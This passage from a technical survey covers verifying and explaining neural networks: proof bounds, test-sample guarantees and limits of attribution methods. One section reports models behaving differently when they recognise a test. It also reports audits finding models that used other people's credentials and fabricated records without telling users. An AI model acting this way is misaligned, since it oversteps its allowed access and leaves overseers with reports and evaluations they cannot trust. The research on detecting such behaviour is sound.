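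Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the explanation requires. These 100 networks had 358 frequencies in total, and for 82% of these the actual errors were all below 10%. The median bound for this group was 40%, compared with 85% for a simple bound that does not use the explanation.

The study bounds the error of one layer but not the accuracy of the network. A 40% error in a layer's output could leave the highest-scoring answer unchanged, while a much smaller error could change it. Bounding accuracy would require comparing the error with the margin between the answers' scores, as the S₅ verifier does.

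### Attempts to extend the method to language models

In all of these studies, people worked out the algorithm and wrote the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a recipe that would work for many models. It starts from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with a single list of features, *u*. For each layer *l*, the crosscoder has a matrix W_l that turns the list into an approximation of that layer's activity. If the approximation at layer *l* − 1 is off by at most ε_(l−1), then the error at the next layer satisfies

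ε_l ≤ K_l × ε_(l−1) + ‖f_l(W_(l−1)u) − W_l u‖,

where f_l is the calculation that layer *l* performs and K_l is the most by which it can magnify a difference. The last term compares what the layer would make of the old approximation with the new one. Repeating the calculation up to the final layer limits how far the model's output can be from the crosscoder's version of it. Adding the distance from that version to the right answer gives an upper limit on the model's loss.

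The last term is hard to bound because the combined effect of two features on a unit may differ from the sum of their separate effects, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. The recipe therefore uses only the strongest feature at each unit and counts the others as error. The team tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature strength at a unit, so the other 70% counted as error.

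They then trained crosscoders with a penalty for such interactions. One raised the share to 80%, but its reconstruction error rose by about 20%. With a weaker penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 63% of the full crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. Strong penalties also made the description less faithful. At the setting that gave the 80% share, the crosscoder kept only half of its original fidelity in the model's second layer.

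The bounds are informative within single layers of this type but vacuous for the whole model. The team presents the proof as possible in principle and considers the measure of interaction the paper's main contribution. The recipe removes the need to write a new proof for each model, but it has not yet certified any model's performance.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) also study auxiliary networks that describe a language model's activity as a list of readable features, but they ask the more limited question of how far such a network can differ from the layer it stands in for. In one example, the features for a request about cultivating a pathogen referred to pathogens. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the strongest features to ones about workplace culture, and a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

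For an auxiliary network *S* that reconstructs a layer's activity *H*, they look for the smallest δ for which a verifier can prove that

every number in H − S(H) is between −δ and δ, for every H in a given region.

The region surrounds the activity that a sentence and its reworded versions produce. This was done for each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet track a whole region of inputs through the full model.

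In GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers. The largest differences that Ladner and Althoff could find by searching also grew, so loose bounds were at most only part of the cause. Retraining the auxiliary network for layer 6 with the verifier's bound in the training goal reduced the certified gap by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features that rewording would leave them among the strongest. A perfectly faithful description of an unstable model would also be unstable, and they attribute the result partly to the model itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases.

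These bounds certify faithfulness but not performance. In terms of the S₅ verifier, they limit the error without providing a margin to compare it with. An accuracy bound would also require defining what counts as a right answer from the language model and proving that the simplified version gives it by a large enough margin.

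## The view that direct testing makes explanations unnecessary

Compact proofs have so far worked only for small networks whose algorithms people already understood. A random sample of test cases gives a guarantee for a network of any size, even if nobody understands the network. People who favour direct testing therefore ask what an explanation would add, since users want to know how a model behaves and can find out by running it.

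### The guarantee that a random sample carries

Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Write *a* for the model's true accuracy on the distribution *P*, and *â* for its score on *n* independent cases from *P*. The score can be far off only if luck runs the same way in many independent cases, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem from 1963, puts a limit on it:

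Pr( |â − a| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side can be at most 0.05. Solving for *n* gives

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2t²) ≈ 3.689 / (2t²).

If *t* is 0.01, or one percentage point, *n* is 3.689/0.0002, which is about 18,450 cases.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights or possible inputs. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, 18,450 cases are about 0.1% of all inputs. Testing that many would typically show that a network's accuracy is at least 98.9%, while the cubic proof gave a lower bound of 95.3% on average. The proof is certain, whereas the bound from sampling has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, but testing about 72,500 cases would reduce that chance to one in a million.

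Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it has to hold for a model of any accuracy. If a model is right about 95% of the time, the normal approximation gives a margin of one percentage point with only about 1,825 cases.

When a model makes no mistakes in the test, a simpler calculation applies. If the model fails on a share *p* of all cases, the chance that *n* independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so *p* is about 3/n. After *n* tests without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

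| Claim, with 95% confidence | Test cases |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is within 5 points of the score | 738 |
| Accuracy is within 1 point of the score | 18,445 |
| Accuracy is within 0.1 points of the score | 1.84 million |
| Failure rate is below 1%, after no failures | 300 |
| Failure rate is below one in a million, after no failures | 3 million |

These figures assume that the reference answers are correct and that nobody used the sample to choose the model. If a developer tests 100 models on the same cases and keeps the best, its score may well be high by chance. Keeping all 100 scores within one percentage point of their true values means replacing the 2 in the formula with 200, which raises the sample size to about 41,470. That is still practical for many tasks, though a compact proof needs no such correction.

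### Running the model in place of explaining it

An accuracy score doesn't show whether a model depends on a watermark, and people use attributions to answer questions like this. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear attributions can do no better than guessing at such questions, and they recommend testing the model more directly. The user first specifies the exact question, including which input changes count and how large an output change matters, and then runs the model on altered inputs.

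Testing the lending program directly takes two runs, one with a higher savings rating and one with a savings rating of 0. The results would correct the false conclusions that Integrated Gradients and SHAP suggested.

Bilodeau and colleagues also work out how many model runs a guarantee would require for a watermark that covers ten pixels. They ask whether changing these pixels by up to δ = 0.05 can change the output by at least ε = 0.01. The tester gives all ten pixels random new values within that range, runs the model, and repeats this *n* times. If the output ever changes, the model depends on those pixels, so the test produces no false positives.

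It can miss a dependence, however. To limit how often that happens, Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output changes by at most *L* times the largest change in any pixel, with *L* = 1 in the example. If one altered film changes the output by ε, then any film whose pixels all lie within ε/L of that film's also changes it to some degree. These films fill a cube with sides of 2ε/L, inside a cube of permitted changes with sides of δ. With *p* pixels, the chance that at least one of *n* random films lands in the smaller cube is

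1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ)ⁿ.

Here the ratio of the sides is 0.4, and 0.4¹⁰ is about one in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the models that depend on the mark, but the formula gives 88% for 20,000 runs and 90% for about 22,000.

Even that is optimistic, because the formula holds only if the smaller cube fits inside the larger one. Suppose the output responds only when all ten pixels brighten by nearly the full 5%. Then only a corner of the smaller cube fits, with sides half as long as the cube's, and a 90% chance can take 22.5 million runs. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of pixels. With twenty pixels, a 90% chance takes about 209 million runs even if the cube fits. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no test based only on queries can avoid this growth in the worst case.

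A hospital can usually avoid the worst case by asking only whether the mark affects the diagnosis. It can paint over the mark on each marked film and compare the diagnoses before and after. The watermark model's answer would switch to "no pneumonia" on the first film. The lung model's answer would not change, and after 300 films, or 600 runs, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that painting over the mark changes fewer than 1% of such diagnoses. This calculation does not depend on *L* or the number of pixels, because the hospital tests one alteration instead of searching through all of them. The test also needs no new diagnoses from a radiologist.

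AI safety researcher Stephen Casper is among those who doubt that attributions add much, even as a source of ideas. An attribution shows which features of one input the model responds to. Casper argues that people could learn the same by looking at how the model handles test inputs and which features go with which outputs. The watermark model supports his argument, since a reviewer who compared its errors at hospital A would find the mark on every false alarm and on no missed case. In the newsgroup data, counting how often each word appears in each subject would have exposed "Posting".

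The horse photographs are evidence against Casper's view, because heat maps revealed tags that people had overlooked for years. But nobody had grouped the pictures by the model's answers and compared them, so a careful look at the test set might also have found the tags. Casper knew of no study that had compared attributions with simply examining examples. He concedes that attributions once taught researchers something new, when scores for individual words helped people write inputs that fooled a text classifier.

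### What a sample leaves out

The sampling guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied the cases, so a score on 18,450 films from hospital A would not expose the watermark model. A score on films from hospital B would, but a model often has to be evaluated before anyone has films from the next hospital. A faithful explanation could reveal in advance that the model relies on the watermark. It could not show whether hospital B stamps its films, so someone would have to ask the hospital.

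Rare failures are also hard to catch by sampling. If a model fails on one film in 100,000, a sample of 18,450 has an 83% chance of containing no such film, yet a program that reads ten million films a year would have about a hundred failures. Showing that the rate is below one in a million requires three million tests without a failure, each with a correct diagnosis to compare against. These tests must be repeated if the model is retrained.

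Testers can deliberately search for failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial audits alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and use. In these audits, AI agents given a large amount of compute look for misconduct. The agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, and others that had fabricated records without telling the user, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Such a search can prove that a failure exists. If it finds nothing, testers can't use the rule of three to bound the failure rate, because the cases were not a random sample.

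An explanation of a few ordinary outputs won't reveal a rare failure either, since the failure may involve features that those inputs lack. A proof that the output stays the same across a range of inputs can rule out rare changes within that range, but it can't rule out that the model gives the same wrong diagnosis for all of them.

Queries also test only what someone thought to ask. Painting over the corner mark doesn't show whether a model relies on the patient's position in front of the detector, one of the shortcuts that DeGrave and colleagues found in COVID-19 classifiers. An explanation can point to a feature that nobody had thought to test, as the heat maps did with the borders around the aeroplanes. It need not be faithful every time to be useful in this way, because a query can then check whether the model uses that feature. But an explanation that leaves out a shortcut gives no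 hint that the shortcut needs testing.

### Models that recognise a test

Sampling also assumes that test cases look like real ones to the model. An X-ray classifier receives only the film, but a language model that carries out tasks receives instructions, files and output from other programs, any of which may show that the task is artificial. Like the watermark, these signs are present in the test and absent in use, and the model's behaviour may depend on them.

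Current models can detect these signs fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test, as 413 did, or from real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did better than its predecessors. A model that can tell tests from real use might still behave the same way in both.

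Infobae reports on a study that OpenAI published in November 2026, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

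The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. They respected the warning in 61.3% of the attempts where they guessed that the test measured whether they would, and in 22.8% of those where they guessed that it measured resistance to malicious instructions. The real cases matched the test only approximately, so some of the gap may come from other differences. Still, testers can't simply lower the score on the assumption that a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

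*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the opposite effect in a small experiment on a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence changed the rate only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from one task.

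Not every study finds that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Models may also detect tests without saying so. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, warns that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

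A model's internal activity can reveal that it recognizes a test even when its output does not. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7. This shows that the activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects what the model does.

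Anthropic's method tries to make that connection. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and an AI judge scores how strongly the readings link awareness of the test to a choice the model made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the judge found such a link in 43% of the transcripts. Correcting the test results would require an estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of that change, or even of its direction.

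One approach is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and run the test again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They knew what the hidden behaviour was because they had trained it in. With an ordinary model, testers would have to show that their adjustment removed the recognition and nothing else that affects behaviour, which is itself a claim about what the model computes.

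## What the theorems say about telling models apart by their explanations

Only someone who can run the model can test it directly. A refused loan applicant or an outside inspector may see only an explanation and have to work out from it how the model behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for many kinds of model, such a reader can do no better than guess. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, which also covers explanations that are not attributions.

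### Choosing between two behaviours

In the framework of Bilodeau and colleagues, the reader sees the scores for one input and must decide which of two behaviours the model has. For example, the model may ignore feature *j*, meaning that the output stays the same when *j* changes by up to δ, or it may respond to *j*. Write *A* for the scores and *r*(*A*) for the probability that the reader answers "responds" after seeing them. Then

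specificity = the lowest value of 1 − r(A) among all models that ignore the feature,

sensitivity = the lowest value of r(A) among all models that respond to it.

Sensitivity and specificity are both worst cases, so a reader who recognises 999 responding models but always misjudges another has a sensitivity of 0. A reader who ignores the scores and answers "responds" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two values always add up to 1 for a reader who guesses this way, and to 2 for a perfect reader.

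The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Whatever rule the reader uses,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

This result needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour further away. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet this condition, and neural networks can easily represent them. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the reader is asking about.

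One corollary concerns spurious features. A reader may want to know whether a diagnostic model ignores or responds to slight changes in a corner mark, but can't tell from the mark's attribution score, whether it is low or high. Another corollary concerns recourse, which is advice on how to obtain a different outcome. The reader wants to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, and can't tell this from the score either. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, 2024) raises a related practical concern that the features attributions rank as important may not be the ones a person has to change, and that advice based on the ranking can be counterproductive.

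### Three models with the same score

Suppose a lender's output depends on a single rating *x*. The applicant's rating is 1 and the baseline is 0. The lender might be using any of these models:

f(x) = x, g(x) = min(2x, 1), h(x) = min(3x, 2 − x).

All three return 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope between those points. The slope of *f* is 1 throughout. The slope of *g* is 2 for half the distance and 0 for the rest, and the slope of *h* is 3 for half the distance and −1 for the rest. The total is 1 each time. With only one feature, SHAP's score is the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is also 1. Every complete method must give a score of 1 here.

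| Model | Score | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

An applicant who raises the rating to 1.1 gains under *f*, gets nothing under *g* and loses under *h*. The reader sees the same score in all three cases and therefore answers "responds" with the same probability, *r*(1). Since *f* responds to small changes, sensitivity is at most *r*(1). Since *g* ignores them, specificity is at most 1 − *r*(1), so sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1.

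The plain gradient would tell the models apart, because it is 1 for *f*, 0 for *g* and −1 for *h*. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it is not a complete method. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, all approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. A small neighbourhood is better for questions about small changes, but the gradient's is so small that it may not cover the change the reader has in mind.

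### The general proof

The argument is much the same with more features and a spread-out baseline. It uses models without interactions, for which the two axioms fix each feature's score as the output of that feature's part of the model minus the part's average over the baseline. The proof takes one model that responds near the input and one that doesn't, and gives them the same value at the input. It then raises or lowers one of them outside the range in question until their baseline averages match too. If the averages differ by *D* and a share *m* of the baseline lies outside the range, the average shift needed there is *D*/*m*, so *m* can't be zero. The parts for the other features are identical in both models, so every score matches.

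For example, suppose the baseline is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a reader wants to know whether the output changes when a rating of 1 falls by up to 0.1. The model f(x) = x averages ½ over the baseline, so its score is 1 − ½ = ½. A second model returns 0 up to a rating of 0.1, rises in a straight line to 1 at a rating of 0.9, and stays at 1 above that. By symmetry it also averages ½ and scores ½, but its output doesn't change when the rating falls from 1 to 0.9, while the first model's output falls by 0.1.

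Real networks usually have interactions, which this construction leaves out. But specificity and sensitivity are minimums over the whole class, so adding models to the class cannot raise them.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorems don't apply to linear models, because a linear model's slope is the same everywhere. A reader can recover a feature's weight by dividing its SHAP score by the feature's distance from its average, unless that distance is zero.

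Bilodeau and colleagues point out that limiting how steep the model can be, known as a Lipschitz condition, does not solve the problem in general. In the one-feature example, a maximum slope of 1 would leave *f* as the only possible model between 0 and 1, but a maximum of 2 would also allow *g*. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, found by a different argument that SHAP scores can mislead people about models that satisfy such a condition.

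For SHAP, the theorem covers the version that fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. According to Günther and colleagues, people mainly use this version in practice.

For models without interactions, an attribution shows what removing a feature would do, provided that removing it means setting it to the baseline. If the rating fell from 1 to the baseline of 0, the output would drop by 1 under *f*, *g* and *h*, which matches the score of 1 in each case. Painting over a watermark is a change of this kind if the baseline is a film without the mark. With interactions, an attribution may not show the effect of removal. Integrated Gradients, for example, gave the applicant's savings a score of 0, although the applicant would have been refused the loan without them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly treats disagreements over the baseline as cases where each score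 correctly answers a different question.

Models like *g* and *h* are worst cases and may be rare. If 90 of every 100 models with a score of 1 respond to small changes, a reader who always answers "responds" will be right 90% of the time, but only because responding models are common, which the reader would have to learn from something other than the explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, on average, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for the model's response more than a quarter of the time. A coin flip would be wrong half the time, so this bound alone does not rule out scores that are somewhat informative on average.

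The team used eight datasets to test whether the problem arises in trained networks. They plotted sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every cut-off on the scores. Guessing gives a diagonal line on this plot, and the curves for Integrated Gradients and SHAP were often close to it. The team did not report the areas under the curves, so it is hard to say how far each method fell short or to compare the datasets.

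More recent evidence is mixed, and shows that a method can be useful for one question about a model and useless for a closely related one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests attributions on sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that rewrite a language model's activity as a list of features, by comparing them with the effects of changing the features directly. Most of the associations between the two did not survive statistical correction, and methods that agreed with one another were no closer to the measured effects. Scores for individual inputs did keep some advantage in predicting the direction of an effect, but averaging the scores removed it. The attributions also did well above chance at recovering sentiment that had been inserted into a text, but failed to locate deletions.

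### Explanations that narrow the possibilities

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a reader with a specific question, while Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation tells the reader anything about the model at all. They first point out that faithfulness doesn't guarantee this, since an "explanation" that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful to what the model computes but tells the reader nothing new.

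Their definition works by elimination. The reader starts with a class *F* of functions that the model could be, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. After seeing the prediction for an input x₀, the reader keeps only the functions that make the same prediction:

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }.

After seeing the explanation, the reader keeps only those that would also have received that explanation:

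F_explain = { g in F_predict : g has the same explanation at x₀ as f }.

The explanation is informative if F_explain is less complex than F_predict. Günther and colleagues measure this with Rademacher complexity, a standard quantity in learning theory. Draw *n* random inputs, give each a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and see how well the best function in the set can match the labels:

R(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ].

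(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because a best function may not exist.) If a set of functions can match any labels on the inputs, knowing that the model belongs to that set gives the reader no information about the model's outputs on those inputs.

Suppose a model takes inputs between 0 and 1 and returns 0 at x₀ = 0, and there is one random test point x₁ with a random label of −1 or 1. If the reader knows that the model is *wx* with *w* between −1 and 1, the best match sets *w* equal to the label and achieves x₁, which averages ½. The gradient at x₀ is *w*, so only one function remains once the reader sees it, and that function's average match with random labels is 0. The gradient is informative because it lowers the complexity from ½ to 0. If the model could instead be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative. Whatever the gradient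 at 0, some function with that gradient still reaches the label at x₁, so the complexity is 1 both before and after the explanation.

Ruling out a few functions is not enough. A decision tree's output is constant between its cuts, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient at x₀ is 0 rules out only the trees with a cut exactly there, and the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as before.

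Günther and colleagues apply the definition to four types of explanation. Two of them, anchors and counterfactual explanations, are new here. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 2 and savings between 1 and 3", together with its precision, which is the share of inputs covered by the rule that get the same class as the original input. A counterfactual explanation is an input that gets a different class from the original. It is strong if it is the nearest such input, which guarantees that every closer input keeps the original class, and weak if it is just one that a search found.

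| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, any polynomial, or a straight line with tiny steep wiggles | A function with limits on both its slope and how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth, or a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | A tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | A tree of any depth | A tree with a known maximum depth |
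| Anchor with precision 1 | | A tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | A tree with a known maximum depth, or a function with a known maximum slope if the reader also learns its output at the counterfactual |
| Strong counterfactual | | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function |

SHAP's failure is more surprising than the gradient's, because SHAP scores depend on a much larger part of the input space. At x₀, they depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A tree of unlimited depth can put each random test input in a tiny box that contains none of these inputs, output the test input's label there, and keep the average the same, so the scores don't change. SHAP fails this way even for models that are sums of one-feature functions,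 where it measures each function's contribution exactly. If the function for income can have any number of steps, its exact contribution at 50,000 doesn't constrain what the model does at 51,000.

In another of their examples, two features always have equal values in the data, but SHAP's scores also depend on combinations of values that never occur. Slack and colleagues used this weakness to disguise discriminatory models.

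For complex models, the explanations that meet the criterion are claims about a whole region of inputs. A perfect anchor resembles the sufficient explanations of formal XAI, except that Günther and colleagues require its rule to cover a share of inputs greater than zero. A sufficient explanation that fixes a continuous feature at one exact value covers a zero share, so by this criterion it would tell the reader little about a model from a rich class. One stated as a range would pass. Strong counterfactuals also pass, but programs rarely return them because they search locally and find weak ones instead.

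A developer can also make a gradient informative by adding a guarantee that it is locally stable, meaning that the gradients at any two points within distance *r* of the input differ by at most δ times the distance between the points. Suppose the gradient at a rating of 1 is 1, with δ = 2 and *r* = 0.3. At a distance *t* above the rating, the slope is then between 1 − 2*t* and 1 + 2*t*, so raising the rating by 0.1 raises the output by 0.09 to 0.11. For *g*, whose gradient at 1 is 0, the same guarantee would limit the change in output to at most 0.01, so a reader could tell the two models apart. The developer still has to establish that the guarantee is true, which for a network requires a verifier.

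### What the definition does not measure

Informative explanations may still be of little use. The definition requires only that complexity falls by any amount, and it doesn't identify what the reader has learned. Günther and colleagues consider a limit β on how fast the gradient can change. At β = 0 the model is linear and the gradient reveals everything. As β grows, the gradient becomes less informative, but nobody has worked out how small β must be for the gradient to be useful in practice. Image classifiers with low curvature can be accurate, so requiring a small β need not rule out useful models.

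The definition also considers one explanation at a time. Günther and colleagues argue that if each explanation is uninformative on its own, a collection of them will be too. They leave open how many informative explanations a reader would need to establish that a model uses a spurious feature. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies a related situation, in which auditors pool many decisions and explanations and check them for consistency, and proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes. Günther and colleagues cite it as evidence that auditing explanations afterwards is difficult.

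They anticipate the objection that a local explanation is meant to explain only one decision, so it is unfair to ask what it reveals about the rest of the function. They answer that every practical method probes the model at other inputs, and that one can't judge a method by looking at each explanation in isolation. This seems right for most uses. Telling an applicant that a low income caused the refusal implies that a higher income could have changed the outcome, which is a claim about another input.

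It is harder to say what the class *F* should be for a trained network. Reviewers rarely know enough to exclude many functions, but a network of fixed size, trained by a standard procedure on real data, is surely not an arbitrary differentiable function. The heat maps that exposed the tags in the horse photographs worked on models for which no one had proved any simplicity condition. Their users also checked their suspicion by cutting and pasting tags, which gave them information that the maps didn't contain. An applicant who receives only the explanation can't run such a check. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people affected by some high-risk systems a right to an explanation, and Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local methods could satisfy it without additional information about the model.

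### Replies and repairs

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that Bilodeau and colleagues offer only a negative result, and for complicated functions. It argues that separate feature scores fail even for very simple functions in which one group of features belongs together, and it scores groups instead. In the two-feature lending program with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 1 if both ratings are present and 0 otherwise. No pair of separate scores adds up correctly in all four cases, but a single score of 1 for the group {income, savings} does. Grouping can't tell *f*, *g* and *h* apart, however, because each has only one feature.

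In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) accept that existing SHAP scores can mislead, but they argue for keeping Shapley values and propose a new definition of the scores that avoids these flaws. They are responding to other criticisms of SHAP, and the theorem would still apply to a redefined score that was complete and linear.

Another repair is to decide which question to answer before computing any scores. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) starts from two specified inputs, such as an applicant's present ratings and the ratings that would win approval. It divides the change in each feature into small steps and shares the difference in output among them. The scores then concern the change the applicant is considering rather than a comparison with a baseline someone else chose.

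Fokkema (2023) proves that no attribution method, even one designed for recourse, can always both point to a change that would help and be robust. Robust means that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the scores. Suppose a model approves any *x* that is at least 1 or at most −1. Someone at 0.1 should move up and someone at −0.1 should move down, so their scores should have opposite signs. If the scores can't jump, someone in between gets a score of 0 and no advice, although moving far enough in either direction would lead to approval. Fokkema suggests allowing a method to return several attributions, which here would mean offering both directions.

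Stability across models creates a similar conflict. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers features that carry nearly the same information, so equally good models can rely on either one. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for different models, so it can't also be stable across them unless it leaves the two unranked. The paper recommends averaging the scores over many models, which restores stability but leaves such features tied. Averaging would remove the difference a reviewer needs to see when choosing between the lung model and the watermark model.

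Other researchers would change the models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* accepts that explanations computed after training can succeed in principle, but attributes their lack of guarantees to how the models are trained. Training rewards only prediction and creates no readable variables that the prediction has to depend on. If it did create them, a reader would know something about the model before seeing any explanation, and Günther and colleagues show that this kind of background knowledge is necessary.

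## What happened when explanations were tried on models with known faults

The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues concern the worst case, so they don't show how often explanations mislead people about ordinary trained networks. Researchers can measure this by deliberately building faulty networks and checking whether explanations expose the faults. Several groups did so between 2018 and 2022. They tested only approximate explanations, and their results are now dated because they used the image classifiers and small text models of those years.

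### Telling a trained network from a random one

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) began with an extreme fault, a network with random weights. If a method produces the same heat map for a trained network and for a copy with random weights, the map can't show what the network has learned. The team randomised the weights in stages, starting at the output, until the whole network was random, and compared each new map with the original. This took 17 stages for their largest network, the photo classifier Inception v3.

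The maps from the plain gradient changed, as did those from GradCAM, which highlights broad regions of a picture. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps did not change, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. A reviewer who approved a network because the map outlined the right object might therefore have approved an untrained one.

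In a second test, the team trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks matched over 95% of those labels. The networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

The results for Integrated Gradients were harder to interpret. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages, yet the rank correlation between old and new scores fell to zero almost at once. This happened because the method roughly multiplies each pixel by its gradient. Suppose a picture has six pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1), in which the ones form a drawing. If the trained gradient is (2, −1, 3, −2, 1, 1), the scores are (0, 0, 3, −2, 0, 1). A random gradient of (−1, 2, −2, 1, 3, −3) gives (0, 0, −2, 1, 0, −3). Every nonzero score has changed sign, but a map that ignores signs highlights the same three pixels both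 times.

Sundararajan and Taly made this objection in *A Note about* (2018), a reply to the team's earlier short paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They added that scaling every map to the same brightness range hides the total of the Integrated Gradients scores. This total equals the change in output from the baseline, and it approaches zero as randomisation destroys the prediction. In the full paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported correlations both with and without signs. They kept their warning about judging maps by eye, because a viewer can't see the total.

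Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of pictures had distorted the test. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the correct map highlights the digit, but a random network may also respond to the digit because the picture contains nothing else. The two maps can then match even if the method works. So they added shapes to the pictures and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and its map for a random network differed from both. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed, and they concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

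Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation and LRP, which do badly on the randomisation test, clearly beat several gradient methods when researchers blurred parts of the image and measured the change in output. One reason is that the randomisation test rewards noise. A common way to compare the maps is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. It includes the factor

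(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero. With variances of 0.05 and *C* = 0.001, the factor is 0.001/0.101, or about 0.01. The test would treat this as excellent sensitivity to the weights, so a method that returned random numbers would get one of the best scores.

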